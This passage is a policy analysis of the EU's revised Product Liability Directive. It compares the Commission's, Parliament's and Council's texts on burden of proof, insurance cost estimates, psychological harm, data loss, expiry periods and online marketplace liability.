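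Parliament went much further. Its committees approved their text on 9 October, by 33 votes to 2 according to Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs adopt their position*. Under that text, a claimant who faced excessive difficulty in proving a case had to establish only that the product possibly contributed to the damage and that a defect was "possible" or was a possible cause of the damage. vzbv supported the change, but the joint letter complained that it lowered the threshold "to an absolute minimum".

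Jones Day thought that the word "possible" would reverse the burden of proof in every case except those where a defect was impossible. This overlooks the first condition, that the court must find that the claimant faces excessive difficulties, but it is a fair description once that condition is met. Very few defects in a complex product are impossible, so Parliament's text would have given vzbv most of what it wanted for the products it worried about most.

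### The battery app under each text

When negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, BEUC gave the example of a battery-saving app that makes a phone overheat and ignite. Suppose this happens and the owner, who has burns on her hand, sues the developer. The fire has destroyed the phone's records. The developer discloses its own files, but they are inconclusive, and the court accepts that she faces excessive difficulties.

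In a hypothetical case, an expert thinks that the battery or the charger may have been at fault and puts the chance that the app was defective at 30%. The law sets no percentage for "likely" or "possible". If "likely" means more than 50%, as the European Law Institute assumed, 30% is too low, but it is clearly enough for "possible".

Now suppose that the developer's files are more revealing, and the expert puts the chance that a defect in the app caused the fire at 60%. The owner still cannot prove to the usual standard, which in many countries requires a high degree of probability, that the app contributed to the fire at all. The results would be as follows:

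| Text | What the owner must show | At 30% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The app contributed to the fire; a defect and its role are likely | No presumption | No presumption, because she cannot prove the app's contribution |
| Parliament's mandate | The app possibly contributed; a defect or its role is possible | Presumption | Presumption |
| Council's mandate | A defect and its role are likely | No presumption | Presumption |
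| Final directive | A defect and its role are likely | No presumption | Presumption |

Even when a presumption applies, the developer can win by proving, for example, that the app was not running that evening or that the battery had a manufacturing flaw. If the fire has destroyed that evidence too, the developer loses.

Either threshold produces wrong results. In a hundred fires like the one with the 30% estimate, where neither side can find better evidence, Parliament's text would make developers pay every time, including in about seventy cases where the app was sound. Under the Council's text, they would never pay, and about thirty people with a defective app would get nothing from its developer. A legislator who thinks companies can spread such losses through prices or insurance may accept the result of Parliament's text, but it is hard to say that this text requires proof of a defect.

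The owner may do better by suing the phone's manufacturer. A phone that bursts into flames resembles the exploding bottle, so a court could presume that the phone was defective without considering whether the defect was excessively difficult to prove.

### What negotiators agreed

Negotiators chose "likely" as the standard. Article 10(4) of the final directive follows the Council's text and has no separate requirement to show that the product contributed to the damage. It adds Parliament's condition that the difficulties must remain despite the disclosure of evidence. Recital 48 explains that the lower standard is meant to help claimants "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof", and leaves courts to decide case by case what is excessively difficult.

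BEUC welcomed the result on the day of the agreement. In BEUC's *EU to better protect consumers in case defective products cause damage* (2023), Ursula Pachl called the burden of proof a key obstacle for consumers and said BEUC was happy to see it eased. She did not mention the shift BEUC had originally sought.

BusinessEurope (2023) reacted the same day and still listed "a reversed burden of proof" among the deal's faults, along with weak safeguards on disclosure. But the agreed text does not reverse the burden, since the phone's owner loses if their case is only 30% likely to be right.

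AmCham EU was more positive three days later, in *Reviewing the political agreement* (2023). It had not yet seen the text, but it was encouraged by a Council press release indicating that "likelihood" had prevailed over "possibility". Because the press release said that a court "may" require proof of likelihood, AmCham EU also hoped that member states would have some discretion in applying the new rules. It was right about the threshold, but under Article 10(4) a court "shall" presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant meets the conditions.

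## Which harm is covered, who pays and what insurance would cost

More claims succeed when they are easier to prove. Their cost to companies also depends on which kinds of harm count, how long people have to sue and which business has to pay. Many companies insure against these claims, and opponents of the proposal cited the price of that insurance.

### How an insurer sets the price

An insurer starts by estimating how many claims a group of similar companies will face and how much an average claim will cost, including legal fees. If 1,000 makers of smart locks together face 20 claims a year, at an average of €50,000, the insurer expects to pay €1 million. Each company then has to contribute €1,000 before the insurer adds its expenses, its profit and a margin for error. If claims become 10% more frequent and 10% more expensive, the contribution rises by 21% to €1,210.

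The insurer also has to consider how long after a sale claims can arrive. A lock sold in 2027 may injure someone in 2036, when medical costs and court awards may be much higher. Some insurers avoid this problem by covering only claims made while the policy runs. The manufacturer then has to keep renewing its cover, and the insurer may later charge more or refuse to renew.

Bauer and Sisto (2023) write in *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a study for the think tank ECIPE, that insurers assess software companies by their number of employees, revenue, type of service, past claims and the amount of personal information they store. Past claims are a poor guide when the law is about to change, so an insurer can add a larger margin, exclude some risks from the policy or decline to offer cover.

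### What the insurers objected to

Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, responded on 15 December 2022. Its *Key messages on the European Commission's proposal for a revision* supported the aim of adapting the law to digital products but argued that the draft would make it harder for insurers to price risk. The accompanying announcement, *EC proposals for liability framework could increase legal uncertainty* (2022), warned that cover could become less affordable and harder to get. Insurance Europe objected mainly to liability that its members could not estimate. Higher liability is not in itself bad for insurers, because companies then need more cover and pay more for it.

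Insurance Europe's clearest example of a risk that is hard to insure was cyber risk, because it keeps evolving. Cyber risk is also hard to spread. Insurers can predict total losses best when claims are independent, but one security hole can open 50,000 smart locks in the same week. Insurance Europe added that nobody can insure inevitable losses, and feared that producers would be uninsurable if a cyber vulnerability counted as a defect. This overstates the problem, because although almost all software has vulnerabilities, a producer is liable only if one of them makes the product less safe than people are entitled to expect and somebody suffers damage.

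Parliament's mandate tied this kind of defect to a breach of legal cybersecurity requirements, which would have given insurers a clearer test. The final directive mentions such a breach only as an example.

Insurance Europe complained that the proposal in effect reversed the burden of proof, and repeated the complaint in the joint letter of October 2023. It wanted objective criteria for deciding when a defect is "likely", a duty on claimants to disclose evidence, and no access to a company's evidence for claims of €500 or less. Negotiators adopted a limited duty on claimants but rejected the other two requests. The federation also wanted fewer software updates to count as substantial modifications, because each substantial modification restarts the liability period. It warned that insurers might otherwise have to add exclusions or raise premiums.

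Insurance exclusions affect injured people as well as companies. The directive does not require producers to buy insurance, and a five-person software firm without cover may go bankrupt before paying a large claim. Insurance Europe did not estimate how many companies would lose cover or how far premiums would rise.

### Where the 25% came from

Bauer and Sisto did give a figure. They wrote that, by the Commission's own rough estimates, the proposal would raise companies' liability insurance premiums by 25% on average. They reached this number by adding up separate estimates from a study of June 2022, which the Commission had ordered for its impact assessment:

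| Change in the law | Companies affected | Estimated rise in insurance costs |
|---|---|---|
| All stand-alone software counts as a product | Software developers | 15% |
| Compensation for damage to digital assets, emotional harm, privacy infringements and discrimination | Software developers, hardware makers | 2–3% |
| Easier proof | Software developers, hardware makers, makers of connected consumer products, drug companies | 4% |
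| No €500 threshold and a longer period for some claims | All industries | 3–4% |

The middle values add up to a 25% rise in premiums for software developers. The same estimates give 7 to 8% for a drug company and 3 to 4% for the maker of an ordinary heater, so the 25% figure does not apply to companies in general. The second row also includes privacy infringements and discrimination, which the proposal did not cover.

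The estimates rest on very little data. Insurers usually sell product liability cover as part of a larger package, so the study team could not tell what share of a premium paid for it. For the number and size of claims, the team relied on "evaluative judgements" based on stakeholders' feedback. It assumed between 1,464 and 3,617 cases a year in the EU, a success rate of 60% and average compensation of €20,000 to €1.5 million for a death. Together with the corresponding assumptions for injuries and property, these figures give total compensation of between about €6 million and €1.3 billion a year.

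The team's middle estimate for the extra insurance cost of covering all stand-alone software was about €9 million a year, or less than €9 for each of the more than one million software companies that the Commission counted in Europe. Either the burden is tiny or the estimate leaves out most of what companies would pay. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, pointed to the second possibility when it found that the Commission had underestimated the compensation costs of businesses without insurance because it had too little data on who was covered.

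CCIA Europe, the French digital industry association AFNUM and the Developers Alliance gave financial support to the ECIPE study. All three represent companies with an interest in keeping software out of the directive, although ECIPE describes the study as independent. Anyone can check the calculation behind the 25% figure, but the funding is a reason to look closely at how the summary uses it. The summary applies the figure to companies in general, although it is the study's highest and is for software developers.

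Bauer and Sisto also tried to measure the effect on the economy. They found that a 10% fall in a World Bank index of regulatory quality goes with 4.6% less value added in the IT industry, but warned that this was a correlation. The index covers a country's regulation as a whole, so the result does not show how much a single liability law would change output.

### Small claims

Insurance Europe expected that removing the €500 threshold for property damage would lead to speculative and even fraudulent claims, because paying a small claim is usually cheaper than fighting it in court. Bauer and Sisto wanted to keep both the threshold and the optional €70 million cap, since one minor defect could give millions of customers a claim.

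Few people will pay a lawyer to recover €80 for a pair of ruined headphones, but EU law now allows consumer organisations to sue on behalf of many people at once. If a faulty charger ruins 100,000 pairs, its maker faces a claim of €8 million. That equals the damage the maker caused, though insurers may see it as a large number of small claims. The old threshold would have shielded the maker from every no-fault claim.

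Neither Parliament nor the Council restored the threshold for property or the cap, and the final directive has neither.

### Psychological harm

The proposal counts "medically recognised" harm to psychological health as personal injury, even when the person is not physically hurt. For example, a woman could claim if a faulty smart lock trapped her in a burning flat and she was rescued uninjured but developed post-traumatic stress disorder and could not work for a year. Germany's insurers, whom Bauer and Sisto quote, wanted to keep the existing scope, and pointed out that people could already get compensation for psychological harm that followed from a physical injury.

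Insurance Europe wanted psychological harm to be clearly defined and assessed individually on medical evidence, as bodily injuries are. It argued that without a common definition, insurers would struggle to assess the damage and disputes would end up in court. Bauer and Sisto also warned of "social inflation", the growth of claims and awards through collective lawsuits, outside funding of litigation and public distrust of companies. They based this mainly on experience in the United States and conceded that it was unclear whether European product claims would follow the same pattern.

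The June 2022 study offers only weak support for these fears. It projected that covering more forms of harm would increase injury cases by 25% in the affected industries, but insurance costs by only 2 to 3%. Costs could rise by less than cases if the new claims are small, or if product claims make up a minor part of the premium.

Parliament's mandate came close to what the insurers wanted. Its recital 17 limited compensation to serious effects that need therapy or medical treatment, and it called for certification by a court-ordered medical expert. But the matching article did not include these conditions, so they would have guided judges without binding them. The Council kept the Commission's wording, according to the European Parliament's side-by-side table.

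Recital 21 of the final directive drops the court-ordered expert and refers to harm that is medically certified, affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. The woman from the flat can therefore start with her own doctor's diagnosis, although the company may dispute it and a national court may still appoint an expert.

### Lost data

Insurance Europe thought that data loss would probably be hard to insure and that the GDPR already offered redress. But the GDPR may not help someone who loses files on their own computer because of a faulty program.

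Parliament and the Council disagreed more about data than about any other kind of damage. Parliament wanted compensation only if the data were destroyed or irreversibly corrupted, the owner did not use them for professional purposes, and the loss exceeded €1,000. That was twice the threshold the Commission wanted to abolish for property damage. The Council kept the Commission's wording, which set no threshold and excluded data only if people used them exclusively for work.

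If an update wipes a laptop and a specialist charges €600 to recover the family photos, the owner would get nothing under Parliament's text and €600 under the Council's. If the update instead destroys an address book that the owner uses for both friends and clients, and restoring it costs €1,500, only the Council's text would cover the loss.

The final directive drops the minimum threshold but follows Parliament in excluding data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses them privately. So the owner can recover the €600 for the photos but nothing for the address book. The preamble also keeps Parliament's point that there may be no loss if the owner can restore the data from a back-up for free.

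Parliament justified its €1,000 floor by the risk of "litigation in an excessive number of cases", a phrase Insurance Europe had used ten months earlier. The phrase comes from the preamble to the 1985 directive, where it explains the original threshold. Both may have taken it from there, so the shared wording is not necessarily evidence of lobbying.

### Injuries that appear late and defects nobody could find

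The proposal, Parliament's mandate and the Council's mandate all kept the general expiry period of ten years. For injuries that are slow to appear, the proposal allowed 15 years, Parliament's mandate 30 and the Council's 20. Negotiators settled on 25 years.

If a waterproofing spray causes a lung disease that appears 22 years after the can went on sale, the patient can still sue under the final directive. Parliament's text would also have allowed the claim, but the Council's would have barred it after 20 years. Under the final directive, insurers may face a claim in 2052 over a can sold in 2027. The 2022 study's estimate of 3 to 4% was based on a 15-year period, so it does not include the extra decade.

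The spray's maker may still avoid liability under the development risk defence if it proves that the defect could not have been discovered at the time, even with the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere. Its own ignorance is not enough. If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after the sale, the test covers that period too. For example, a lock company that still supplies updates cannot rely on the defence once researchers have published a way to find the flaw.

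Under the development risk defence, the injured person bears the cost of a danger that nobody could have known about. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties opposed this. Without the defence, insurers would have to price a risk for which they have no past claims.

The proposal removed member states' freedom to exclude the defence, and Parliament's mandate did not restore it. The Council's mandate would let states keep their existing exclusions. They could also introduce new ones for specific types of product if these were necessary, proportionate and justified by a public interest such as public health. A state planning a new exclusion would have to notify the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion.

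Article 18 of the final directive follows the Council's position. A patient's chances of compensation may therefore depend on where she lives, even though the directive is meant to make the rules uniform. An insurer that covers a company across the EU can face different risks for the same product in different countries.

### Online marketplaces

BEUC gave the example of a hair dryer that overheats and catches fire. If the owner bought it through an online marketplace from a trader outside Europe, she may not find anyone in the EU to sue. BEUC doubted that the proposed rule would have much effect and wanted wider liability for marketplaces.

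Article 7(6) makes a marketplace liable only if three conditions are met. First, there is no identifiable importer, authorised representative or fulfilment company in the EU. Second, the marketplace presented the product, or handled the sale, in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the marketplace itself or a trader under its control was supplying it. Third, the buyer asked the marketplace to identify a responsible business, and it failed to do so within a month. A marketplace that clearly names the independent trader on its product page will usually not be liable, even if the trader has disappeared, because the second condition is not met.

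BEUC's criticism was justified for marketplaces that only connect buyers and sellers. But those that also store and ship a trader's goods can be liable as fulfilment companies if there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU, whoever the buyer thought was selling the goods.

The rule hardly changed during the negotiations. The European Parliament's table has almost the same wording in all three columns, and the final directive keeps it in Article 8(4). The condition about the average consumer comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which Parliament and the Council had adopted only in October 2022. They probably didn't widen liability because that would have meant reopening the compromise they had reached in that law. Bauer and Sisto report that the Commission had considered strict liability for marketplaces before it made its proposal, but gave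 priority to other options.

Parliament's mandate allowed member states to compensate people through funds for particular sectors if no business was liable or the liable businesses were insolvent, provided that the funds used no public money. The final directive keeps this option but says only that such funds should "preferably" not use public revenue. Member states do not have to create the funds, so people harmed by a defective product may still get nothing.

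### A later look at insurance

Parliament also wanted the Commission to check later whether companies could still get product liability insurance, and the final directive kept this request. Under Article 20, the Commission must report on how the law is working by 9 December 2030 and every five years after that, and each report must cover the availability of such insurance. To test Insurance Europe's warning, the Commission will need figures that its 2022 study lacked, above all on how many companies have cover and what share of the premium is for product liability.
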